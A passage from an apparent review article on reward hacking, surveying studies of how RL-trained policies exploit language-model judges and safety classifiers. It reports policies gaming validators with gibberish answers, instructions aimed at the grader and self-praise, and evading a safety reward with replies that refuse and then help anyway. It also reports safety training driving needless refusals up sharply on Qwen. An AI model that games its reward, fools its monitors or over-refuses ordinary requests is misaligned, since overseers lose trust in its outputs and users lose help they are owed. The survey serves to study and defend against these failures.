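| 0.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.762 | 60% → 91% | 33% → 11% | 0.83 |
| 0.5B | OLMo-2-7B | 0.829 | 59% → 94% | 33% → 21% | 0.85 |
| 0.5B | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.842 | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% | 0.67 |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.844 | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% | 0.82 |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.885 | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% | 0.37 |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.677 | 78% → 99% | 61% → 43% | 0.97 |
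| 1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.697 | 65% → 93% | 61% → 44% | 0.80 |
| 1.5B | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.702 | not logged | 61% → 46.5% | 0.98 |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.808 | 69% → 90% | 61% → 59% | 0.65 |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.873 | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% | 0.41 |

The last column measures how far the policy got in exploiting the judge's false passes. Wang set a pass mark for each pair before training, so that 80% of correct answers passed, and then tracked the share of wrong answers above it. If that share was $F_0$ before training and $F$ during steps 101 to 150, the depth is

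$$h = \frac{F - F_0}{1 - F_0}$$

A depth of 0 means wrong answers pass no more often than before, and a depth of 1 means they all pass. For the 0.5B policy and the Qwen2.5-7B judge, the share of wrong answers that passed rose from 16% to 47%, which gives a depth of about 0.37.

Hacking was shallower with judges that had a higher AUC, with a rank correlation of −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). The interval is wide, and Wang calls it optimistic because the 12 pairs share judges and policies. Even so, this is the best evidence among these experiments that a validator's ability to tell good outputs from bad ones protects it against hacking during training. Wang compared the judges' verdicts with the truth, apart from a small rate of errors in reading the final answers, and measured the damage independently of the judge.

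However, neither policy got much better at mathematics under any judge. Average accuracy on the held-out problems never rose by more than 4 percentage points in any of the 12 pairs. It ended where it had started under the best judge and collapsed under the weakest ones. The mistakes the judges missed were ordinary. For example, the Qwen2.5-7B judge gave 0.82 to a solution that correctly worked out three children's drawings as 5, 8 and 28 but then added them up to 31.

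A flat result could also mean that the policies could not learn more in so short a run. Wang tested this by repeating the training with the answer key as the reward. The 1.5B policy gained 5.4 points (interval 1.3 to 9.6), so its lack of progress under the judges was due to the judges. The 0.5B policy gained 2.2 points, which is too little to distinguish from zero, so its lack of progress under the judges is not evidence against them. However, an inability to learn would not explain its fall from 33% to 2% under the OLMo-2-1B judge.

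Wang also tested the idea that a judge is safe as long as it is much more capable than the policy. In the clearest comparison, a 3B judge had a larger advantage over the 0.5B policy than a 7B judge had over the 1.5B policy, but the 0.5B policy reached a depth of 0.5 about 3.5 times sooner. This result does not support choosing a judge by its size relative to the policy, although twelve pairs were too few to separate the effect of the judge's own quality from that of its advantage statistically.

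All of these judges were general-purpose models. Wang does not extend the finding to fine-tuned judges, because earlier work on mathematics found that more accurate verifiers could still be hacked, especially after fine-tuning. Every judge in Liu and colleagues' table had been fine-tuned on the gold judge's scores. That may be why agreement was a poor guide there, since fine-tuning can raise agreement on familiar replies without making a judge harder to fool with unfamiliar ones.

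### Exploited errors and the overall figure

Very low agreement is still a warning sign. In *PROBE*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) trained a model to audit a flight-booking assistant by posing as a customer and trying to get the assistant to break any of 20 rules. The auditing model was rewarded when a verifier flagged a violation, so a wrong flag acted as a false pass, rewarding the model for a violation that had not happened.

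Programs checked 16 of the rules. For the other four, the training reward relied partly on a language-model judge. The team had tested whether the judge repeated its verdicts, but not whether they were right. It repeated them more than 90% of the time. Two of the paper's authors later labelled 208 cases and disagreed with each other on one. The judge matched their shared verdict in 39.6% of cases, with a kappa of 0.084, close to chance. It flagged 77% of the cases as violations, whereas the human labellers flagged 20%.

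One of the four rules required the assistant to get explicit confirmation before changing a booking. During GRPO training, the judge's flags for this rule rose from 133 to 302. A program that checked for booking changes made without prior confirmation found none in the flagged cases. The assistant hardly ever changed anything. In the final evaluation of the GRPO model, it made 461 searches, held six flights and booked three. The figures come from a single training run, and Mishra and colleagues saw no such rise with DPO, a method that learns only from the best and worst output in each group.

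The damage was small because the judge supplied only part of the reward and repeated flags for the same rule within a conversation soon stopped adding to it. When programs rescored all 20 rules, the best models had exposed violations of 11 rules instead of 12, and the ranking of the methods did not change. Still, a few hours of labelling before training would probably have shown that the judge was unfit to score that rule.

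A validator can have the same kind of fault even when its overall figure is respectable. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CRITICHACK*, trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The reward came from Robometer, a model that scores how well camera images of an attempt match the instruction. Before training, Robometer's AUC was 0.850 for telling successes from failures, but only 0.539, barely above the chance level of 0.5, for telling successes from attempts that opened the wrong drawer.

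The overall AUC is an average of the AUCs for each kind of failure, weighted by how common that kind is. About 17% of the failures involved the wrong drawer. Most of the rest achieved very little, and Robometer recognised them easily, with an AUC of about 0.91:

$$0.17 \times 0.539 + 0.83 \times 0.91 \approx 0.85$$

Training against Robometer raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points, but it also raised the rate of opening the wrong drawer by 10.9 points, which a developer who watched only the success rate would have missed. Training on the simulator's record of whether the task was complete raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.6 points, the latter within the margin of error. On a physical robot, the policies trained against Robometer opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of trials, compared with 10.0% for those trained on the simulator's record.

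Luo and colleagues explain this by comparing the average score of each outcome with the average across all the policy's attempts. Before training, wrong-drawer attempts averaged 0.61, slightly below successes at 0.64 but far above the overall average of 0.32. Training therefore moved the policy away from low-scoring failures and towards both successes and wrong-drawer attempts. The error was harmful even though Robometer, on average, ranked these two outcomes in the right order. In a safety setting, a policy that mostly complied with harmful requests could learn to refuse some of them and disguise its compliance with others. Comparing average scores before training can help predict which errors a policy will exploit.

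### How far agreement predicts the outcome

Gao and colleagues expected that two reward models with the same error on held-out labels would be equally robust when used as training rewards, regardless of their size or how much data they were trained on. They found only weak evidence for this, although all their reward models shared one design and one source of labels.

Later results suggest that agreement is a better guide when comparing similar validators than when comparing different kinds. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, larger score-only judges delayed reward hacking and allowed a higher peak. In each of the three model families where Wang compared two or more sizes, the policies exploited the larger judge less deeply. The pattern was weaker across families. With the same policy, OLMo-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B had nearly the same AUC (0.829 and 0.842), but the depth of hacking was 0.85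 for one and 0.67 for the other.

Changing how a judge scores answers can make it less accurate but more useful as a training reward. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had judges mark medical and scientific answers against a checklist, either as true or false on each point or with a rating from 0 to 10. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, ratings matched the majority verdict of three stronger models less often than true-or-false marks did in all four settings tested. Yet the policies trained on ratings scored higher in seven of eight comparisons.

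Ratings produced fewer ties between answers to the same question, so GRPO had more differences to learn from, as Landesberg's and Razin and colleagues' results would suggest. Most gains were small. The largest with this judge was from 0.557 to 0.589 on a set of research questions, and the final grader was one of the three models used to define accuracy. In another comparison, more accurate judging was usually more useful for training too. Asking the judge for its verdict before its written critique gave the highest accuracy in five of eight settings and the best policy in 12 of 16. Zhang and colleagues therefore claim only that accuracy and usefulness do not always align.

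The most direct test of the argument from agreement would vary a validator's agreement with people and then have people score the trained policies. None of these experiments did this. Mishra and colleagues came closest, using one judge and collecting human labels after training. The other experiments measured agreement with a model, an answer key or a simulator. They can show that high agreement can coexist with reward hacking, but they cannot establish a level of human agreement above which a reward is safe.

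Developers nevertheless draw that kind of conclusion from agreement figures. *$R^3$* (2026), which trains robots to reason in words, compared its judge with the majority verdict of three people on 100 responses from the model before reinforcement learning. The judge matched the majority on 90 of them, with a kappa of 0.837. Two other judges did about as well, and *$R^3$* concludes that its reward signal is "reliable and insensitive to judge choice". This result is a good reason not to reject the judge, but Liu and colleagues' judges also agreed about equally well with their standard, and the choice of judge still determined how well the trained policies did by that standard.

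Every mismatch was between a score of 0 and a score of 0.25, which is more reassuring than the 90% figure. Such small errors would matter little in a group of mostly good responses, but they could matter a great deal on a hard prompt, because GRPO rescales scores within each group. If seven of eight responses score 0 and the judge wrongly gives the eighth 0.25, that response gets an advantage of about 2.6, the same as if it had scored 1.

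## Which validator errors a model learns to exploit

Even a serious flaw in a validator affects training only if the policy writes outputs that trigger it. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small language model to judge whether mathematical answers match the correct ones. Fine-tuning raised the judge's average recall from 0.49 to 0.62 and its precision from 0.68 to 0.73 on a fixed test set. But after about 450 iterations, a policy trained against the judge began submitting single symbols and gibberish, which the judge marked as correct.

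The original judge, without fine-tuning, was also easy to fool. In direct tests it accepted answers made only of symbols 24% of the time, yet the policy trained against it never exploited this. Huang and colleagues suspected their policies were too weak to do so.

### Exposure

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, propose a more specific explanation. GRPO can reinforce a pattern only when the policy produces it and the judge rewards it. They therefore multiply the two rates to get the pattern's exposure, which they express as rewarded outputs per training step:

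$$\text{exposure} = N \times \hat{p} \times \text{FPR}$$

Here $N$ is the number of outputs per step, $\hat{p}$ is the share of the starting policy's outputs that show the pattern, and FPR is the judge's false-pass rate on those outputs.

Suppose the policy writes 256 outputs per step, 3% of them show a pattern, and the judge passes that pattern 60% of the time. The exposure is 256 × 0.03 × 0.6, or about 4.6 rewarded outputs per step. In the main experiments, exploitation set in after a pattern had been rewarded between 234 and 804 times. At a constant 4.6 per step, that would take 51 to 174 steps. But the rate rises as training makes the pattern more common, and the curve Lyu and colleagues fitted to their runs predicts onset at about step 58.

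If the judge passed a pattern 90% of the time but the policy wrote it only once in 10,000 outputs, the pattern's exposure would start at 0.02. At that rate, the policy would be rewarded for it about seven times in 300 steps. This flaw would still rank as the worse of the two in a test of the judge alone.

### Thirty-six runs with planted patterns

Lyu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on mathematics problems, with a judge's verdict as the only reward. They studied 14 kinds of non-answer, including stray symbols, random characters, bare claims of correctness and instructions addressed to the grader. The policy rarely produced these on its own, and only 19 of its 174,760 responses matched any of them.

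The team therefore planted the patterns by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some of them with non-answers. They made three starting policies this way. Each pattern made up 0.3% of the examples for one policy, 1.2% for another and 4.0% for the third, and which policy got which share varied by pattern. Before training, the team sampled each starting policy to see how often it wrote each pattern, and tested each judge on 471 problems to see how often it accepted each pattern.

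The 36 main runs used seven judges. The 24 core runs covered every combination of four judges, two levels of prompt difficulty and the three starting policies. Nine more runs tested whether the results carried over to three other judges, and three control runs had no planted patterns. A pattern counted as exploited once judge-accepted wrong outputs of that kind had risen by at least 5 percentage points in two consecutive evaluations.

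Models exploited validator errors in 12 runs. The table shows how well four measurements, all taken before training, separated exploited patterns from unexploited ones, as measured by AUC.

| Measurement | Runs in which it named the first exploited pattern | AUC in the core runs |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 | 0.974 |
| False-pass rate alone | 6 of 12 | 0.937 |
| Starting frequency alone | 2 of 12 | 0.847 |
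| Judge's accuracy on ordinary answers | cannot rank patterns | 0.379 |

An AUC of 0.379 is worse than chance, but it is based on only four judges, whose accuracy fell in a narrow range from 0.933 to 0.985. It shows that accuracy on ordinary answers didn't protect these judges from exploitation, but not that more accurate judges are easier to exploit. A judge with an accuracy of 0.985 accepted no pattern on more than 0.4% of problems, and no policy exploited it. Policies did exploit a judge with an accuracy of 0.979, in all three of its runs on hard prompts.

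That second judge was the fine-tuned one from Huang and colleagues' study. Lyu and colleagues trained the same starting policies against it and against the original model. The fine-tuned judge passed two of the patterns on 63% and 61% of problems, while the original passed them on 13% and 37%. The policy exploited the original judge in only one run. That was also the only run where the original judge's highest exposure exceeded 1.92, the lowest exposure of any exploited pattern in the main runs. So the original judge had flaws too, but they mostly earned too few rewards for the policy to learn to exploit them.

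The false-pass rate alone has a high AUC, so the main runs don't clearly show how much the policy's own habits add. Six further runs tested this by planting only two patterns each, at 3% to 3.8% of the examples in total. In four runs, the judge passed one pattern more often, but the policy wrote the other 3.6 to 5.6 times as often. In the other two, the policy wrote one pattern slightly less often, but that pattern had three times the false-pass rate. Exposure correctly predicted which pattern would be exploited first in all six runs. The onset also fell within the predicted range each time, though always before its midpoint.

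### Hard prompts

All 12 cases of exploitation in the main runs occurred on hard prompts, which the policy had originally solved once or twice in eight attempts. On easy prompts, which it had originally solved five to seven times, the policy did not learn to exploit any pattern, even those with exposures of up to 9.4.

The way GRPO normalises rewards explains much of this. If the judge scores eight outputs as 0 or 1 and passes a share $q$ of them, each passing output gets an advantage of

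$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

The factor of 7/8 comes from using the sample standard deviation. If an exploit is the only one of eight outputs to pass, its advantage is about 2.5. If five honest answers also pass, its advantage is about 0.5. Early in training, the vulnerable judges passed 19% to 23% of outputs on hard prompts and 61% to 67% on easy ones, so a rewarded exploit's advantage was about 2.6 times as large on hard prompts.

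The judge also rejects the pattern some of the time, and a rejected output has a negative advantage. On average, the pattern gains only if its false-pass rate is higher than the share of all outputs that pass. Its expected advantage is proportional to

$$\frac{\text{FPR} - q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}$$

A flaw with a false-pass rate of 60% has an expected advantage of 1.0 when 20% of outputs pass and −0.1 when 65% pass. The same flaw therefore becomes more common on hard prompts and less common on easy ones. When Lyu and colleagues replaced exposure with starting frequency times expected advantage, the AUC rose from 0.974 to 0.993. The hard and easy prompts came from different mixtures of sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole difference between them.

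### Blocked patterns and later takeovers

A developer who discovers an exploit can add a rule that rejects it. Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with one pattern blocked this way. In two of them, they blocked the pattern with the highest false-pass rate, and the first pattern the policy exploited was the same as in the original run. In the other two, they blocked the pattern the policy had originally exploited first, and it exploited a different one only 10 and 20 steps later than in the original runs.

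Exposure correctly predicted the first exploited pattern in three of these four runs. In the fourth, the judge passed 30% of outputs with the predicted pattern, barely more than the 26% it passed across all of the starting policy's outputs. Training therefore barely reinforced that pattern, and the model first exploited the one ranked third by exposure.

A broader fix may last longer. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, describes an exploit that nobody had planted. During reinforcement learning, an agent learned to put increasingly complex code in its tool calls, which overwhelmed the judge and led to false passes. The developers added a general style check and saw no further reward hacking in follow-up experiments.

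Exposure does not predict what happens after the first exploit. In six of Lyu and colleagues' runs, a second pattern took hold later, and in each case the judge passed it more often than the first. Once an exploit fills most of a group, the share of outputs that pass approaches that exploit's false-pass rate, so only a pattern with a higher rate can still gain. In three of the runs with two planted patterns, the second had replaced the first by step 300, although its exposure before training was only 0.89 to 1.46. In a long run, the pattern with the highest false-pass rate may therefore eventually dominate even if its exposure was low at the start, but only if the policy still writes it occasionally. In one run, the pattern with the higher false-pass rate had disappeared from the outputs, and the first exploit remained dominant.

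### Biases added to a clean judge

Non-answers to mathematics problems are crude, and many validators have subtler faults, such as a preference for a certain tone. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied these in an environment called CHERRL. (This is not the Wang who measured the depth of hacking in school mathematics.) One judge scores a response against a rubric, and another checks for a chosen feature. The reward is

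$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + \alpha\, b$$

where $b$ is 1 if the response has the feature and 0 if not, and $\alpha$ is 0.5 in the main runs. "Clean" means only that the score contains no added bonus. The features were particular words, a warm closing tone, self-praise and a rigid format.

Wang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on two tasks, following instructions and answering medical questions, with one bias per run. They also used the runs to test an agent that searches training logs for reward hacking. They dated the onset of reward hacking to the first step at which two smoothed signals had both crossed a threshold. The signals were the gap between the biased and the clean reward, and the share of top-scoring responses with the feature the bias favoured. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most common onset step. Some onsets were sharp, but changing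 the thresholds moved the format bias's onset from step 301 to as late as step 443.

The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight settings. Wang and colleagues tried to explain the timing with an odds ratio, measured over the first 60 steps:

$$\text{OR} = \frac{s\,/\,(1-s)}{f\,/\,(1-f)}$$

Here $s$ is the share of successful responses that have the favoured feature, and $f$ is the share of failed ones that have it. A response counts as successful if its clean score is above 0.5. If 6% of successful responses and 11% of failed ones praise themselves, the odds ratio is about 0.5. A ratio of 1 means the feature is equally common in both groups.

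| Task | Favoured feature | Odds ratio | Onset (step) | Benchmark score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 |
| Instructions | rigid format | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | particular words | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 |
| Medical | self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 |
| Medical | particular words | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 |
| Medical | warm tone | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 |

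Within each task, exploitation began later when the odds ratio was lower. Rewarding good responses also makes any feature that often accompanies them more common, so the model soon starts receiving the bonus for that feature as well. Training doesn't increase a feature in this way if it mostly accompanies bad responses.

The finer differences are less convincing. When Wang and colleagues repeated two of the runs with a smaller and a larger bonus, the word bias on medical questions still had a much earlier onset than the format bias on instructions, despite its lower odds ratio. They nonetheless concluded that the relationship held at every bonus size. Unlike exposure, the odds ratio also leaves out how common a feature is. Wang and colleagues suspect that two settings showed no hacking because the feature was too rare for the policy to discover in time. The late onset of self-praise, which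 appeared in both tasks, is the most solid part of the result.

Self-praise also did the most damage. Self-praising policies scored well below policies trained without a bonus, which scored 33.3 on the instruction benchmark and 47.4 on the medical one. A 300-step trial run would not have revealed the self-praise bias in either task.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, similarly found that the damage from a verifier's error depends partly on whether the feature it rewards tends to appear in right or wrong answers. They made an arithmetic verifier pass any answer that contained a chosen word or phrase. If the phrase was common at the start and tended to appear in wrong answers, accuracy collapsed. If it tended to appear in right answers, accuracy usually levelled off below what a correct verifier would have achieved. Phrases that were rare and tended to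 appear in wrong answers mostly disappeared. The verifier's overall error rate did not explain these outcomes. In another test, a verifier that accepted near misses on only one side of the correct number made fewer errors at the start than one that accepted them on both sides, but it produced a worse policy.

How soon a model finds a bias and how fast the bias then spreads seem to depend on different things. In CHERRL, a larger bonus made the onset earlier. For the word bias on medical questions, it moved from step 133 to 91 to 70 as $\alpha$ rose from 0.3 to 0.5 to 1.0. But the bonus hardly changed how fast the format bias spread afterwards. The share of top-scoring responses with the rigid format took about 140 steps to grow from 20% to 30% at every bonus size. The share with the word bias grew from 20% to 60% in fewer than 30 steps. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to how hard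 each feature is to write. When they asked the untrained policy for each feature directly, it produced the format 66% of the time and the others at least 95%.

### An equivalent check for a safety validator

Policies also find exploits that nobody planted, as Huang and colleagues' run and the *Gaia2* agent show, but nobody has tested whether exposure would have predicted those. The figure of a few hundred rewards may not carry over to other training runs, because Lyu and colleagues always used 256 outputs per step, and in a larger batch the same number of rewards would be a smaller part of each update. *SimHack* (2026), a study of when hacking begins, found that the same starting policy can start hacking at very different points under different training recipes. The wider evidence also comes mostly from one model family. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey by Gupta and Joshi (2026), 44 of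 the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model, as did Lyu and colleagues and Wang and colleagues.

Checking the validator alone would take less work, and it can succeed when researchers guess the exploit correctly. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained policies to explain access-control decisions, a task where a program can compute the true quality of an explanation exactly. Before training, they measured how often each of several flawed verifiers preferred the worse of two explanations, and whether it tended to score too high or too low. These measurements and a short pilot run predicted the kind of failure but not the amount of damage, which was 0.22 in the original set-up and between 0.02 and 0.10 in ten replications. Policies exploited the verifiers that scored too high by padding their explanations with irrelevant reasons. The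 test explanations already included padded ones, so the method depended on someone having thought of padding.

That guess is harder for a safety validator. Lyu and colleagues had a list of known patterns and could recognise each by rule. The corresponding safety patterns might be replies that open with a refusal and then help anyway, or that hide a dangerous detail among warnings. No simple rule identifies these patterns, and any list of them would be incomplete.

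Measuring the false-pass rate also requires labels from outside the validator. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that training records cannot supply these labels. The prompts, outputs, scores and gradients are the same whether every accepted output is good or some are harmful, as long as the validator's verdicts are the same, so no monitor that uses only those records can distinguish the two cases.

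Collecting the labels could take a lot of work. Estimating a false-pass rate to within about 10 percentage points takes roughly 100 examples of the pattern. If the policy produces it in 1% of replies, people would have to read about 10,000 replies. Researchers could write the examples themselves, but Lyu and colleagues found that false-pass rates for particular wordings differed from the average for their kind by up to 67 percentage points. The rate measured on handwritten examples might therefore be wrong for the policy's own versions.

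Most safety rewards are graded, so the check would have to replace the false-pass rate with the pattern's average score and compare that with the average for other replies to the same prompts. Luo and colleagues made this kind of comparison between wrong-drawer attempts and the robot's overall average. The check would need separate results for different kinds of prompt, especially those where the validator rejects most of what the policy writes, because a single false pass receives the largest advantage there. It would also have to be repeated during training. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring a verifier's errors on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of a run, since a pattern that was too rare to matter at the start may have become common by the end.

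## A safety classifier tested as a reward, from offline checks to human audit

In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) measured a safety validator's errors before, during and after training. Mu and colleagues had taken similar steps with their rule-based grader, but Lee and colleagues also tracked how much of the remaining harm the validator missed as training went on.

The validator was Jev, a commercial decision model from TypeSafe that answers a question about a text with a probability and writes no text. The team asked it whether a response gives content that meaningfully helps cause harm to people, property or society. In the main runs, the reward was $1 - p$, where $p$ is Jev's probability of harm. Scoring a whole run cost about two dollars. The question is rather broad for this kind of model. TypeSafe AI's *Introduction* recommends questions that a knowledgeable person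 could answer in a few seconds, and advises splitting up any that require weighing several factors.

Developers can back up a cheap judge with a stronger one by setting a confidence threshold. Jev's confidence in a verdict is

$$c = \max(p,\, 1-p)$$

If the confidence is below the threshold, the response goes to the stronger judge, called the delegate. With the study's threshold of 0.93, any response with a $p$ below 0.07 passes without going to the delegate. A harmful response in that range is a confident false pass. Most of the training runs did not use a delegate, so in those runs the threshold only determined which false passes counted as confident.

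### The four stages

Lee and colleagues propose four stages for validating a judge of this kind.

1. Before training, the developer fixes the question and the threshold. The threshold is the lowest one at which the confident verdicts match human labels at least 95% of the time on 100 calibration responses.
2. Offline checks compare the validator with human labels on existing responses, to find out whether its confident errors are mostly false passes or false alarms.
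3. The developer trains a policy against the validator while two reference judges score the outputs. If the amount of confidently passed harm clearly falls, the validator passes this stage. If it clearly rises, the developer needs another validator or another form of reward.
4. People label outputs from the end of training. This audit decides the cases that the third stage leaves open.

When the validator changes version, the developer repeats the offline checks, confirms that the old threshold still meets the 95% rule, and trains again with the new version. A different validator has to go through all four stages.

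Only the threshold rule was fixed before the study began. The other criteria came from the study's results, so they still need to be tested on a different validator.

### Offline checks and a change of version

The human labels came mainly from WildGuardTest, a public set of prompts and responses that *WildGuard* (2024) introduced with a safety classifier of the same name. Three annotators judged each response, and the majority judgement became the label. The annotators agreed only moderately on whether a response was harmful, with a Fleiss' kappa (a kappa for more than two raters) of 0.50.

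Jev confidently passed 30 of the 267 harmful responses in the test, or 11.2%, and made no confident false alarms. It was confident about roughly 1,300 of the 1,609 responses, so its confident verdicts were about 97.7% accurate. Because most of the responses are safe, Jev satisfies the 95% rule even though about one harmful response in nine gets through unchecked.

The judge never confidently flags a safe response, which is convenient for a moderation filter. When it is used as a reward, though, all of its confident mistakes reward harmful responses, which is the more dangerous kind of error. Raising the threshold to 0.99 cuts the confident false passes to 1.9% of harmful responses, but it also sends 63% of all responses to the delegate, so the judge is no longer cheap to run.

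Lee and colleagues tested Jev against one obvious trick by appending opinions, appeals to authority and claims of safety to the harmful responses. At most 1.7% of Jev's "harmful" verdicts flipped, and none of the confident ones did.

During the study, TypeSafe replaced version 1.13.0 of Jev with 1.14.0. Rescoring all 4,324 offline items cost 14 cents. The new version made 29 confident false passes on WildGuardTest and again no confident false alarms. The two versions agreed on 98.2% to 99.3% of items, depending on the dataset. Some of the difference may be noise. *Typed Decision Models* (2026), an audit of the early evidence on such models, cites a test in which 4 of 510 labels changed when Jev received the same requests twice.

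The old threshold still met the 95% rule, so the team kept it. Choosing again would have lowered it to 0.86 because of one or two calibration responses, which shows that 100 responses are too few to set the threshold precisely. The training stage is a weaker test of the version change because the team trained Llama policies only against the old version and Qwen policies only against the new one.

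### Blind spots that classifiers share

A second classifier would help if it caught what Jev missed. Lee and colleagues tried two open ones, Llama-Guard-3 and WildGuard, and set their thresholds so that each delegated as many responses as Jev did. Of the 267 harmful responses, Llama-Guard-3 confidently passed 29 and WildGuard 33, close to Jev's 30. Llama-Guard-3 missed 15 of the 30 that Jev confidently passed, and WildGuard missed 16. If the errors were independent, Llama-Guard-3 would have missed about three.

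Some of this overlap may come from labelling errors. If most annotators wrongly called a response harmful, every good classifier will appear to miss it. A few such responses are likely, given a kappa of 0.50 among the annotators. But they would have to account for most of the shared misses to explain all of the overlap beyond what chance predicts.

Larger language models seem to share errors with Jev as well, at least outside safety. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared Jev with three fast, low-priced language models on essays, chatbot replies and other texts that people had graded. On the errors Jev was most confident about, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts repeated Jev's wrong answer, when 50.3% would have done so if the errors were independent. Rao and Callison-Burch had expected more difference, since Jev returns only probabilities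 and the language models reason before they answer. More expensive models from the same companies repeated the errors too.

It is unclear whether choosing the second judge from another company helps. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors coincide more when the models come from the same developer, and when each model is more accurate. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one.

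### The share and the amount of passed harm

Lee and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO for 300 steps, drawing eight responses to each of 32 prompts at every step. About 40% of the prompts asked for something harmful. On the other prompts, the basic reward was Jev's probability that the policy had not refused. The main reference judge, Qwen3Guard, scored all 76,800 responses from each run. The second judge, gpt-oss-120b, scored all responses to harmful prompts and a sample of the rest.

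The team describes confidently passed harm with two figures. Suppose a policy answers 1,000 harmful prompts early in training. The reference judge calls 100 of the answers harmful, and the validator confidently passes 15 of those. The share of harm that passes is 15 out of 100, or 15%. The amount is 15 out of 1,000, or 1.5%. Later, the reference judge calls only 20 of 1,000 answers harmful, and the validator passes 5 of them. The share has risen to 25%, but the amount has fallen to 0.5%. The two are linked:

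$$\text{amount} = \text{rate of harmful answers} \times \text{share that passes}$$

Lee and colleagues call this pattern concentration. Training reduces detected harm faster than missed harm, so the validator misses a growing share of the harm that remains. They call it escape when the amount of missed harm rises. If 60 later answers were harmful and the validator passed 30 of them, missed harm would have doubled to 3% of all answers, even though the policy produced less harm overall.

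The number of harmful answers that the validator confidently passes is a better guide to whether the reward is doing damage than their share of all harmful answers, because a rising share may only mean that training has removed the harm that was easy to detect. The share is still useful for monitoring the trained policy with the same validator. In the concentration example, it rises from 15% to 25%.

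The team compared the first 50 steps of each run with steps 150 to 299 and counted a change as significant only if its 95% interval excluded zero. By Qwen3Guard's labels, the amount of passed harm fell in all 11 runs that used Jev's probability as the reward, significantly in seven. The other four went to human audit. By gpt-oss-120b's labels, the amount fell in 10 of the 11. The share rose in most of the runs, so a developer who watched only the share would have suspected escape in almost every run.

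The table shows four of the Llama runs, two with the probability reward and two with a pass/fail reward that gave 1 if $p$ was below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. HarmBench is a benchmark of harmful requests, and attack success is the percentage of them that the policy carries out. Attack success was 28.7% before training.

| Reward | Harmful answers | Share that passes | Amount that passes | HarmBench attack success after training |
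|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, run 1 | 10.3% → 3.0% | 14.3% → 18.1% | 1.48% → 0.54% | 4.0% |
| Probability, run 2 | 13.9% → 4.0% | 12.5% → 32.1% | 1.74% → 1.30% | 15.3% |
| Pass/fail, run 1 | 17.1% → 16.5% | 14.1% → 23.9% | 2.41% → 3.93% | 16.3% |
| Pass/fail, run 2 | 19.5% → 12.4% | 10.3% → 30.2% | 2.00% → 3.74% | 16.7% |

The HarmBench column deserves little weight because, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge, checkpoints from the same run often differ more than the reward designs do. In the second probability run, attack success was 1.3% at step 200 and 15.3% at step 300. In another run, which used gpt-4o-mini's verdicts as the reward, it dropped from 73.0% to 1.7% between steps 100 and 200.

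On Qwen, part of the improvement seems to have come from refusing more. The untrained model refused 17.9% of the prompts in OR-Bench-Hard, a test for needless refusals. After training on Jev's probability, it refused 47.8% in one run and 76.9% in the other. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes the same problem in a simpler set-up, where a policy trained with a reward from Qwen3Guard alone became nearly perfectly safe by refusing extremely often. Lee and colleagues included a reward for answering ordinary and borderline prompts to prevent this. It seems to have worked on Llama, whose refusals fell in both runs.

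### A case that one reference judge missed

Two further Llama runs used WildGuard instead of Jev as the validator, again with a probability reward. These were the safest runs in the study by Qwen3Guard's labels. Harmful answers fell from 8.8% to 0.4% in one and from 10.1% to 0.6% in the other, and passed harm stayed at around 0.2%.

According to the second reference judge, gpt-oss-120b, however, the amount of passed harm rose in both runs. The increase was significant in one run, from 0.95% to 2.01%. Most of the responses behind that rise opened with a refusal and then supplied what the user had asked for. Qwen3Guard labelled only 18 of these 310 responses unsafe. Scores on StrongREJECT, another benchmark of harmful requests, were also worse after training than before, although HarmBench attack success fell to 4.0% and 6.3%.

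A developer would fear this sort of exploit from a safety reward, and nobody had planted it. It also shows a weakness in the third stage. Qwen3Guard and WildGuard are both classifiers built to detect unsafe text, and a reference judge that shares the validator's blind spot will miss harm that has only changed form. Lee and colleagues therefore require two reference judges and send a run to the human audit if the second finds a significant rise. They did not carry out that audit for the WildGuard runs, so the evidence of escape rests on one judge's labels and a benchmark.

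### Probability and pass/fail rewards

Both pass/fail runs in the table met the criterion for escape. The amount of passed harm rose by 1.5 percentage points in one and 1.7 in the other, although the validator was the same as in the probability runs and HarmBench attack success improved. These figures may understate the problem because they count only harmful answers with a $p$ below 0.07, while the pass/fail runs gave full reward to any answer with a $p$ below 0.5.

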